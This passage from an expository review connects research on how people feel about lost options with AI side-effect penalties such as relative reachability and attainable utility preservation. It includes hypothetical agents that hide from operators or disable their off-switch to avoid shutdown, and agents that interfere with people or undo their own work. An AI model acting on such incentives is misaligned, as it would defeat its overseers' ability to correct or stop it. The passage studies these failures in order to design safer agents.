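Only the students who had considered the CDs and made a choice were willing to pay more. An earlier experiment with restaurant coupons and 43 university staff showed the same pattern. The higher price looks like a mistake, because if thinking about the CD had made students notice new merits, those who thought about it without choosing should have offered more too.

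Turner's theory allows for this unease because it makes felt impact depend on belief. Suppose each CD is worth 12 to a student, who expects to get one of them. If the student's estimate stays at 12, choosing shouldn't disappoint them. But if they have been daydreaming about both CDs, their estimate may have crept up towards 24 and then fallen back to 12 when they had to choose. Their unease would then be a prediction error caused by an unrealistic forecast.

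Two of the imaginary cases support this reading. In each, one woman expects to have everything she wants (two holiday packages, or a rental car with both a sunroof and a CD player) and then learns that she must give something up, while the other woman never had that expectation. These cases produced the largest differences in discomfort in the first study, 4.7 and 3.0 points. A woman who expected two holidays and gets one has suffered an ordinary loss by the on-policy count.

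The discomfort also depends on how well the remaining option replaces the lost one. Participants thought that someone choosing between two rare Beatles albums would feel worse about the rejected one if the albums had different songs than if they shared nearly all their songs. This resembles Turner's observation that a failed plan stops hurting when the person thinks of another that is almost as good.

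Letting people change their minds can backfire, even if choosing feels like losing. Psychologists who study how people predict their own feelings have found that people tend to be less satisfied with a choice they can still reverse than with a final one, yet most want to be able to reverse it. A final choice gives them a reason to make the best of what they have. When two items are similar, wanting the chance to exchange them may therefore be a mistake about one's own future feelings. But the chance to exchange a pair of boots has option value if they might leak.

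### Paying to be the one who decides

Some people may want to keep a choice because they like being in charge. This is hard to show, since whoever makes a decision usually also gets a result closer to what they want. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for separating the desire to be in charge from the desire for a better result.

Bartling and colleagues wanted to know whether people would accept a lower expected return to keep control of a decision. In their experiment, one participant, the principal, can choose a task and how much effort to put into it, or leave both choices to an agent with different preferences. A principal who delegates can require a minimum level of effort. A higher minimum makes delegation more attractive, so at some minimum the principal is indifferent between delegating and deciding. Each alternative then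 amounts to a gamble for money, and the principal can value the two gambles separately, with no decision right attached.

Suppose a principal is indifferent between deciding and delegating, but values the gamble that comes with deciding at 100 and the one that comes with delegating at 115. Being the one who decides must then be worth 15 to them. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide in this way, beyond the outcomes it brought them.

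This result fits the no-coulds rule, because a principal who keeps the right goes on to use it. If they enjoy being in charge, losing the right takes away something they expected to have. Paying to keep it isn't irrational either, at least with one's own money. But enjoying being in charge doesn't explain why players in the door game pressed the free button, since they would have been just as much in charge if they had let the doors vanish.

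### Surprise and regret

The rule would be easier to defend if feelings really followed prediction errors, as Turner claimed. The most direct support comes from Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. They had 26 people choose repeatedly between a certain amount of money and a gamble, and asked them every few rounds how happy they were. A simple formula described the answers:

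happiness = a constant + w₁ × recent certain rewards + w₂ × recent expected values of accepted gambles + w₃ × recent prediction errors

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how much each part matters, and older rounds count for less. A prediction error here is what an accepted gamble pays minus its average payoff. For example, a gamble that pays 100 or nothing with equal chances has an average payoff of 50, so winning brings an error of +50 and losing brings −50.

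People's happiness depended on these recent expectations and surprises, not on their total earnings so far. The same pattern appeared among more than 18,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones. Someone who is well ahead can therefore feel worse after losing a gamble than someone who is behind but has just won, much as Turner's theory implies.

However, the errors in this formula come only from gambles that people accepted. The experiment supports the idea that a disappointing outcome feels like a negative surprise, but it doesn't show whether people also cared about the gambles they had turned down.

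In *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task*, Lohrenz and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of 54 people who repeatedly decided how much of their money to invest in a market. They looked at "fictive" errors, the difference between a person's actual gain and the best gain they could have made. Suppose someone with 100 invests 40 and the market rises by 10%. They gain 4 but would have gained 10 by investing everything, so the fictive error is 6.

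These fictive errors helped to predict how people changed their next investment. They also matched activity in brain regions involved in valuing and choosing, alongside signals for ordinary prediction errors. So the brain keeps track of at least some "coulds". This is useful because people can learn as much about the market from a gain they missed as from one they made.

It is less clear that this counts against the no-coulds rule. A learning signal in a scanner may well accompany regret, but it is not necessarily a feeling. Nobody in the experiment could have known that investing everything would turn out best, just as nobody can know which lottery ticket on the shop counter will win, so V* would not count the missing 6 as a loss either. But if felt impact includes regret, it cannot consist only of ordinary prediction errors.

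The players in the study by Navarro and colleagues could see exactly when each option would disappear, so an accurate forecaster would feel no jolt when a counter reached zero. Yet people worked to stop the counters from running out. We can't tell from the number of clicks whether they wrongly expected to feel a jolt or whether the disappearance really is unpleasant even when it is no surprise.

### Which possibilities people consider

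In the experiments described so far, the experimenters supplied the options, but outside the laboratory people have to think of their own, and they leave out many. Phillips and Knobe, in *The psychological representation of modality*, argue that three things determine which possibilities people take seriously: whether an event is physically possible, how probable it is and whether it is morally acceptable.

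People who miss a flight because of a traffic jam imagine that the road had been clear. They rarely imagine that an ice storm had delayed the plane, although that would also have let them catch it. They also tend to imagine people behaving well instead of badly. Young children often say that improbable or wicked acts are impossible, and some say that a wicked act would require magic.

Phillips and Knobe explain this with an idea from the study of language. When people say that John "can" do something, they mean roughly that he does it in at least one of the possibilities they are considering. Those possibilities depend on the context. For example, people naturally say "You can't keep treating her that way" to someone who plainly could, because they are leaving out the possibilities in which people behave badly.

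The "coulds" people have in mind are far fewer than those covered by V*. Most people have never considered stealing from their neighbours an option, so they won't feel poorer when a neighbour buys a better lock, even if theft would have been profitable. Under the no-coulds rule, they also lose nothing, because they were never going to steal.

The two explanations differ when someone is quite likely to behave badly. If only probability mattered, people would treat whatever they expect someone to do as the most relevant possibility. But Phillips and Knobe cite evidence that moral judgements have a separate effect. When deciding what caused an outcome, people still tend to pick an immoral act even if it was extremely likely and a neutral one was not.

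These experiments are about how people judge events, not how they feel when they lose an option. Still, they suggest a weaker version of the no-coulds rule, in which people can feel the loss of an unlikely option if they regard it as normal and good. For example, if a power cut stops the sad person from working, they lose very little by the on-policy count. But working is an ordinary thing to do, and they may believe they should be doing it. Under the weaker rule, they could be much more upset than we would predict from their own record.

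## How impact measures penalise lost options

The best-known impact measures for artificial agents count the states an agent could bring about, or the goals it could achieve, whether or not anyone would ever want it to. People, by contrast, ignore most of the things they could do and hardly notice when an option they never considered disappears.

Most of these measures have the same basic form. At each step, the agent receives

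task reward − β × deviation of the present state from a baseline

The baseline might be the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and the weight β sets how heavily deviation from it is penalised. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain why they prefer a penalty to a ban on irreversible actions. An agent crossing a room can go round a vase and lose only a little time, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it. A suitable penalty is larger than the benefit of the time saved by walking into the vase, but smaller than the reward for the omelette.

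### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure options by how easily the agent can reach each state of the world:

R(x; y) = the highest expected γ^N under any policy, where N is the number of steps from x to y

If γ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching y. Because the formula uses the best policy, R is an optimal value, V*, for a goal that rewards only arrival at y.

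An older idea was to penalise an agent for losing the ability to return to its starting state. But that penalty reaches its maximum after a single irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next 99. Relative reachability instead compares the agent's access to every state:

deviation = the average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(present; s), 0)

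Imagine a cleaning robot that can drive down a staircase but not up it. Its world has four states, which are the places where it can be: the landing, the bedroom next to it, the hall below and the kitchen beyond the hall. From the landing it can reach all four. Once it has driven down to the hall, it can reach only the hall and the kitchen. If γ is 1 and the baseline is staying on the landing, the deviation is

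(1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5

Suppose the owners have carpet only downstairs and would never have sent the robot back upstairs. An on-policy count shows no loss, because the robot would have stayed in the hall and kitchen anyway. Relative reachability still gives 0.5, because some policy would have taken the robot to the bedroom.

The calculation changes slightly if γ is 0.9:

| Place | Reachability from the landing | Reachability from the hall | Loss |
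|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hall | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The average loss is now 0.475. The measure also penalises the robot for moves it can undo. Going from the landing to the bedroom takes the robot one step further from everywhere else, which brings a penalty of about 0.07. With γ at 1, there would be no penalty for the trip.

Driving downstairs brings the kitchen closer, but the formula counts this gain as zero. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains as well can make it harder for an agent to make changes that people want. They also do not let gains cancel losses, as a measure of the agent's total control over its future would. If an agent destroyed a vase and put a plate of sushi in its place, its total control might stay the same, but a state-by-state comparison would still count the loss of every state that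 contains the vase.

The average gives all states equal weight, so losing access to the bedroom counts as much as losing access to the kitchen. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often care much more about reaching some states than others and suggest that a later version could learn weights from human feedback.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner built on this work by replacing states with goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a game with many rounds, in which the designers write a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct their mistakes. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, they can fix the reward and lose little, but if it breaks expensive equipment, they can fix the reward only after the damage is done.

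Their method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, uses a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent is not asked to pursue. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the return the agent would get by taking action a in state s and then doing the best it could for that goal. The penalty adds up how far an action changes these values, compared with doing nothing:

PENALTY(s, a) = the sum, over auxiliary goals i, of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

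SCALE(s) = the sum, over auxiliary goals i, of Q_i(s, nothing)

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Dividing by SCALE makes the units irrelevant, since doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both sums. The weight λ has the same role as β. Turner and his co-authors loosely interpret λ as the designers' view of how wrong the main reward might be.

Suppose the robot on the landing has two auxiliary goals. One gives a point for every step in the bedroom, the other a point for every step in the kitchen, and γ is 0.9. If the robot does nothing for one step, it can still reach the bedroom two steps from now and stay there, which is worth 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. The other values follow in the same way.

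| Auxiliary goal | Q if it does nothing | Q if it drives down | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Kitchen | 7.29 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| Total | 15.39 | | 8.91 |

The penalty divided by the scale is 8.91/15.39, or about 0.58. With λ at 0.67, the usual setting in the experiments, driving down lowers the robot's reward by about 0.39. The robot would still go downstairs for a job worth 1, but not for one worth 0.3.

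Relative reachability is a special case of this approach, with one auxiliary goal for each state and a penalty for losses only. AUP gives designers more control over which options count, because they can choose the goals. In practice, Turner and his co-authors mostly generated them at random.

### Why gains count too

The penalty also counts gained options, because an agent can gain options by escaping human control. In the stair example, being closer to the kitchen therefore adds 0.81 to the penalty. This seems perverse, because nobody minds if a robot gets better at reaching it.

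Suppose a factory robot predicts that if it does nothing, its operators will switch it off. Once off, it can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so their values under this do-nothing baseline are close to zero. If it hides from the operators, it keeps all its options, which is a gain compared with the baseline. A penalty for losses alone would therefore not penalise hiding, whereas a penalty for absolute changes would penalise it heavily. Losses still have to count, because a penalty for gains alone would give the robot no reason to avoid switching itself off.

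Even then, the basic formula can miss an attempt to avoid shutdown. Turner and his co-authors consider an agent whose only auxiliary goal gives a point for each step the agent stays on. The agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If γ is 0.99, disabling the switch now gives a value of 100. Doing nothing now gives 99, because the best policy for this goal would disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1, even though the agent is choosing between staying on indefinitely and being shut down.

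Here, counting what the agent could do makes the penalty too small. Doing nothing looks almost as good for the auxiliary goal as disabling the switch, because the agent could still disable it a moment later. The remedy is to use a model of the world to look further ahead. The agent compares disabling the switch and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout. It stays on in the first case and is switched off in the second, so the penalty is large. The corrected calculation combines a forecast of where the agent ends up if it stays passive with the best it could do from there.

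### Why the penalty uses optimal values

Turner held that people feel impact according to what they expect to do, which is an on-policy value. Yet every Q_i in his penalty assumes that the agent will do the best it can for goal i. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) assume that some "true" reward would describe everything the designers care about, although nobody can write it down. They can tolerate an agent that wastes time pacing the factory floor, but not one that destroys the possibility of doing well by the true reward later.

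Suppose designers want a robot to make chairs and tables, but reward it only for chairs. The robot never uses the table saw, so breaking it doesn't change the robot's on-policy value for the true goal. But the designers will eventually notice the mistake and correct the reward, and the robot will then need the saw. The optimal value for the true goal falls as soon as the saw breaks, so it reflects the damage before the robot needs the saw. This explains how Turner could use optimal values here and on-policy values for felt impact.

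The designers don't know the true goal, so the agent has to protect it by protecting other goals. This works only if actions that damage one goal tend to damage many. In examples from Turner and his co-authors, spilled paint sets back every goal that involves a clean factory floor, and someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly. If the values of most goals rise and fall together like this, a few random goals might stand in for the true one. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by environment.

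### Choosing a baseline

A penalty for lost options also depends on the baseline against which the loss is measured. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the world changes even when the agent does nothing, so the agent can be penalised for losses it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. When the customer eats the sushi, every state that contains it becomes unreachable. An agent penalised for that loss has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

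The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. Suppose the agent's job is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. In the inaction world the vase is broken, so after the rescue the world stays different from the baseline and the agent keeps being penalised. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty.

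To prevent offsetting, Turner and his co-authors introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase. At the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase safe, so putting it back in danger would bring a new penalty.

Each baseline makes a different assumption about why the world suits people. A starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged things as they want them. An inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange them that way. A stepwise baseline allows people to keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

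Comparing one step at a time can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, it would break whether or not the agent did anything more, so the damage has become part of the baseline. Both research groups deal with this by simulating what happens if the agent does nothing for some time after each choice. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, because a comparison at a single future moment misses anything that happens after it.

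### Tests in small grid worlds

Both groups tested their penalties in grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli used five, each with a possible side effect that the agent's main reward didn't account for. In the first, the agent could push a crate into a corner and never get it out. In the second, it could bump into a person. In the third, it could finish its task only by disabling its off-switch, so the best outcome was to accept shutdown. The fourth used a vase on a belt to test for offsetting, and the fifth used a pallet on its way to a person to test for interference.

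In the main trials, AUP had 30 random auxiliary goals per trial and trained for 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. Other trials changed one design choice at a time to test which ones mattered. In the table, "yes" means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Offsetting | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
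| AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP without looking ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Every penalty protected the crate and the person. AUP also passed the off-switch and offsetting tests, but relative reachability failed both. In this experiment, relative reachability counted only losses and used an inaction baseline. The AUP variants with those features failed the same tests, so the difference probably has little to do with counting goals instead of states. Turner and his co-authors expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains.

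They also found that five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate. They argue that if the values of different goals were unrelated, it would have taken a huge number of random goals to get one that resembled "don't have side effects". This supports their claim that a few goals can stand in for many, at least in a world with only dozens of states.

The agent never reached its goal when the weight λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the scale, and the reward of 1 for reaching the goal became 1 − λ. The designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent did something useful.

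In a later version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested three ways of measuring deviation with each of the three baselines. They trained agents for 10,000 episodes and repeated each test with 20 random seeds, scoring the desired behaviour as 1 and the unsafe behaviour as 0. In a world with a box that the agent could push into a corner, the old penalty for no longer being able to reach the baseline state scored 0 with every baseline. Moving the box in any direction was irreversible, so this penalty gave the agent no reason to choose the less harmful one. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

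The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of measure. In the sushi restaurant, an agent scored 0.8 without a penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility both reduced its score to 0 when they used the starting state as the baseline, so a badly designed penalty was worse than none. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well in the sushi, vase and box worlds.

These tests show that the penalties can work, but only under favourable conditions. The researchers built the worlds to display particular faults. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the value of β that scored best on a measure of safe performance hidden from the agent. Real-world designers would have no such score for side effects they hadn't thought of.

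### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Why should anyone care about states that an agent will never visit? Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, answer that people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. So instead of subtracting a penalty, they add a reward for being able to carry out a possible next task:

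extra reward in state s = β × D(s) × the average, over possible tasks i, of V*_i(s)

Each possible task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the next task's goal. V*_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach task i's goal from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. We can read 1 − γ as the chance that the current task stops now and the next one begins.

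For the robot on the stairs, with γ at 0.9, the average is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81)/4, or about 0.90, on the landing and 0.475 in the hall. The penalty for driving down is therefore about 0.43, before multiplying by β and D. This is less than the 0.475 that relative reachability gives, because being closer to the kitchen now offsets some of the loss.

In this simple form, the method encourages interference. An agent that wants to keep every future task possible has a reason to take food away from someone who is about to eat it. Krakovna and colleagues analyse a world with two states, in which doing nothing leads permanently from the first to the second. An agent with no other task will keep the world in the first state unless the task of reaching the second is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the task of reaching the first. If γ is 0.99, that is 100 times as likely.

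One solution is to imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one receives the reward only when both succeed. If some food would have been gone anyway, the second agent fails every task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

When the outcome of every action is certain, the reward for each task depends on whichever agent is slower. On the landing, the robot gets about 0.90 on average. In the hall it gets 0 for the landing and the bedroom, 0.9 for the hall and 0.81 for the kitchen, because it has to wait for its imaginary partner to come down the stairs. The average there is 0.4275, so driving down lowers the average by exactly 0.475. In such worlds the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues proved that the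 method gives no incentive to interfere.

Krakovna and colleagues also changed their minds about the baseline, and recommended the inaction baseline over the stepwise one. Suppose an agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door is left open. With a stepwise baseline and simulations of the future, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing would also break the vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline runs from the start and still contains an intact vase, so it gives the agent a reason to close the door. Closing the door is a kind of offsetting that people want, but a rule that compares single steps doesn't distinguish it from putting a rescued vase back on the belt.

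In the experiments, agents could interfere with the sushi, break a vase, push a box into a corner or trap boxes while collecting coins. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode at the end of training. "Reversibility" means a reward for being able to return to the start, and "approximate" means that a small neural network estimated the values.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
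|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility measure failed when the task required an irreversible act, such as picking up a coin that then disappeared. The future-task reward with a baseline prevented every unwanted act when the researchers could calculate it exactly. With three coins and three boxes, however, the exact method ran out of memory, and an agent using the approximate method still caused about one side effect per episode. The researchers set β to the highest value at which the agent could still complete its task, so they didn't need to know the side effects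 in advance.

### From grid worlds to SafeLife

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a million states has a trillion pairs to compare. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder set of tests called SafeLife. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) stated that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which also used SafeLife, observed that work on side effects had mostly stayed within simple grid worlds.

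SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Small disturbances can spread unpredictably, and the levels have billions of possible states. The agent earns points for creating or removing cells of certain colours. Its reward doesn't depend on green cells, and the side-effect score measures how far their final pattern differs from the one that would have formed without the agent.

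Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks in 2020. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Randomly rewarding individual states, as in the grid worlds, would have made the auxiliary values far too hard to learn. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could get, and usually another 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty. The comparison agent used the same learning method without a penalty.

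| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Nobody had any reason to maximise the auxiliary goal, yet preserving the agent's ability to maximise it saved many green cells. Turner and his co-authors suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the best achievable score for a wide range of goals, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage. They couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, even though extra goals had helped in the grid worlds.

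"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" also tested a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its initial state. This penalty protected green cells better than AUP on two tasks where little changed by itself, but the agent earned less reward than it did with AUP. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP penalised the agent little for moving a crate that it could move back, which probably left the agent freer to work.

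The results depended on the settings, and the AUP agent stopped moving altogether when λ was too large. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. The penalty applied only to what the agent learned to do, so the agent could still cause serious damage during training.

### Later descendants

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to robots, describing a planner that considers the expected effort of later tasks. In one example, a robot has to put three blocks in coloured regions, one task at a time. A planner that considers only the first task moves another block out of the way into the blue region, then has to move it again when the second task needs that region. The anticipatory planner puts it straight into the white region, which takes slightly more effort. It values an option to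 the extent that losing it would make likely tasks take more effort, which is closer to forecasting future tasks than to surveying every reachable state.

Other researchers have kept the form of AUP but changed what it compares. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses such a version in a design for corrigible agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. His agent has five rewards, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. He weights them so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on the others.

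The fourth reward is a version of AUP for agents that can't observe the whole state of the world:

penalty = the average, over auxiliary utilities u, of |expected u before the action − expected u after it|

The expectations depend on what the agent believes about the present state, not on the best returns it could achieve by pursuing u, so the calculation involves no optimal policy. An auxiliary utility can still refer to an unused option. One of Nayebi's examples equals 1 if the off-switch would work if pressed, and 0 otherwise. If an action lowers the agent's confidence that the switch works from 95% to 60%, the expected utility falls by 0.35, even if nobody was ever going to press the switch. The agent preserves this "could" because the designer chose it, and can ignore the many others that the designer did not choose.

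Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an agent that maximises these rewards perfectly will wait for human approval and leave the switch working. In a longer game with imperfect learning, he proves a limit on the chance of failure. Both proofs are about idealised agents and assume that designers can measure each of the five rewards well enough.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, identify three obstacles to using the original AUP. Someone has to compute the optimal values of the auxiliary goals, nothing in the method tells designers how to set λ for a desired level of safety, and it offers no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. They replace the optimal values with scores from several overseers, which may be weaker AI models:

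penalty = the sum, over overseers i, of |score_i(action) − score_i(cautious alternative)|

Overman and Bayati's system raises λ after an action that did harm and lowers it after one that didn't. Over time this keeps the rate of harm near or below a chosen target, as long as the system can observe the harm and the cautious alternative is safe. When they tested the method on language-model agents, the rates of harmful behaviour mostly stayed close to the targets. An overseer can score an action on honesty or fairness without considering what the agent could do afterwards, so this penalty no longer has to measure lost options.

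## What goes wrong when closing off possibilities is penalised

Penalties on lost options can give an agent a reason to take away a diner's plate, to leave poison on a shelf or to limit its own future choices. Krakovna and colleagues wrote relative reachability and AUP as versions of one formula, which makes it easier to find the source of each fault:

deviation = the sum, over sources of value x, of w_x × f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(present))

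In relative reachability, a source of value x is a state to reach, while in AUP it is a goal to pursue. V_x is the best the agent could do at reaching that state or pursuing that goal, and w_x is the weight given to x. The function f either ignores gains or counts them the same as losses. Some faults come from V_x, because it covers everything the agent could do. Others come from the baseline or from the choice of sources and weights.

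### Which options to list

Almost every act closes off some possibility. Someone who strikes a match, for example, can never return it to its unstruck state. A penalty can't treat all such losses as serious, so its result depends on which options its designers list and how they weight them.

Suppose a robot can break a vase or paint a white wall yellow, and can undo neither. The vase and the wall each have two conditions, which makes four states, and the robot can reach all of them at first. Either act puts two states out of reach, so with γ at 1, relative reachability gives each act a deviation of 0.5. Now suppose the robot gets a sharper camera that distinguishes nine patterns of faint pencil marks on the white wall. The robot can make these marks and rub them out, but nobody cares about them. The wall then has ten conditions and the room has 20 states. Breaking the vase still removes half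 of the states, but painting the wall removes 18, so the deviation for painting rises to 0.9.

Krakovna raised the same worry about the real world. She expected penalties to depend mostly on things like heat and the positions of air molecules, since most randomly chosen goals would reward some arrangement of the air. An agent that can't perceive air molecules would treat states that differ only in the arrangement of the air as the same. But poisonous gas in a room is also hard to perceive, so designers may not want to limit the agent's senses to what people notice.

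The discount factor is one way to weight lost states without any knowledge of human values. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, notes that relative reachability gives less weight to a lost state the harder it was to reach from the baseline. If γ is 0.9, permanently losing a state one step away counts as 0.9 before averaging, and losing one 20 steps away counts as 0.12. But distance is a poor guide to importance, since a hospital 20 streets away matters more to most people than the flower bed next door.

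Making the whole penalty larger or smaller can't correct a bad set of weights for different effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases 10 kg of toxic waste and another releases 50 kg of oxygen for the same output. The system will prefer the toxic reaction however small the penalty is, and if the penalty is large enough, it will shut the plant down.

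Turner replied that AUP largely avoids the problem because it compares abilities rather than states. He imagined goals that reward an agent for seeing certain colours. A yellow wall hardly affects the agent's ability to achieve them, because it can look elsewhere, but ruining its surroundings would affect that ability a great deal. He expected that anything that greatly changed an agent's power would also change how well it could achieve almost any goal, including absurd ones. The best evidence for this is that five random goals were enough to protect the crate in his grid world. But that world contained no air molecules, and in SafeLife he and his co-authors first used a network to compress what the agent saw, and this compression also determines which differences count.

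Krakovna later worked out when an attainable-utility measure would give the same penalty however finely the agent described the world. Suppose people care whether a room has a vase but not whether the vase is green or blue. If the auxiliary goals reward only the presence of a vase, giving the agent a camera that distinguishes the colours doesn't change the penalty. If designers generate random goals from the finer description, some goals will reward green vases more than blue ones, and the penalty will change. To leave out colour, designers have to know that people don't care about it.

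Designers therefore seem unable to choose the weights entirely without human values. They can put those values in the weights, the list of goals or the description of the world. Krakovna accepted this and thought it mattered little, because an impact measure only has to be easier to design than a full account of what people want. She pointed to a method by Rohin Shah and co-authors that infers what people care about from the state they have left their surroundings in. An intact vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have been walking round it. Designers still have to give the method a list of features, such as vases. Lindner and his co-authors regard the choice of values as an open problem, and warn that designers can get it wrong just as they can get the original reward wrong.

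### Keeping the means to do harm

A list of everything an agent could do includes the harm it could do. Suppose a kitchen robot finds a bottle of poison. It can leave the bottle on the shelf, pour the poison safely away or put it in the soup, and it can't reverse either of the last two. Pouring the poison away makes two of the three states unreachable, the full bottle and the poisoned soup, and poisoning the soup rules out the full bottle and the safely emptied one. With γ at 1, relative reachability therefore gives both acts the same deviation, 2/3.

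If there were ten dishes the robot could poison instead of one, the kitchen would have 12 states, and pouring the poison away would put 11 of them out of reach, raising the deviation to 11/12. The robot's penalty for getting rid of something therefore grows with the number of ways it could be used to hurt people.

This fault comes from counting "coulds" whether or not anyone wants them. It would not arise if V_x measured only how well the owner could achieve her own goals, because her best plan never involved poisoned soup. AUP avoids it if none of the auxiliary goals reward poisoning people, but designers who generate goals at random can't be sure of that.

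Designers can also make disposal part of the task and reward it enough to outweigh the penalty. This works for dangers they have foreseen, but an impact measure is supposed to help with those they haven't. A better defence is that an impact measure only has to stop an agent from causing harm. Krakovna and colleagues say that if doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the agent has not caused it, so it isn't a side effect. A robot that leaves the poison where it was adds no danger, and the owner can still pour it away. That may be good enough if the owner knows about the bottle, but not if only the robot has noticed it.

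Penalties can discourage unexpected benefits in the same way. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the system running the chemical plant discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. An impact penalty would give the system a reason not to remove it.

### Interfering with a meal

An agent that tries to keep every state reachable has a reason to stop a person from eating dinner, because eating is irreversible. To define this incentive to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues remove the reward for the agent's task, leaving only the reward for being able to do possible future tasks. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy then earns more than the baseline policy.

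Suppose a diner will eat a meal if the agent does nothing. The next task is equally likely to require the meal to be eaten or uneaten, γ is 0.9 and β is 1. By their formula, an agent that does nothing earns a total of 0.545, while one that keeps the plate from the diner forever earns 0.95. The second agent earns more because it keeps both states reachable, whereas eating the meal can't be undone.

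This fault arises because the agent is penalised for changes that other people make, which an inaction baseline would exclude. A penalty that counted changed objects instead of "coulds" would also give the agent a reason to save the meal if it compared the present with the starting state.

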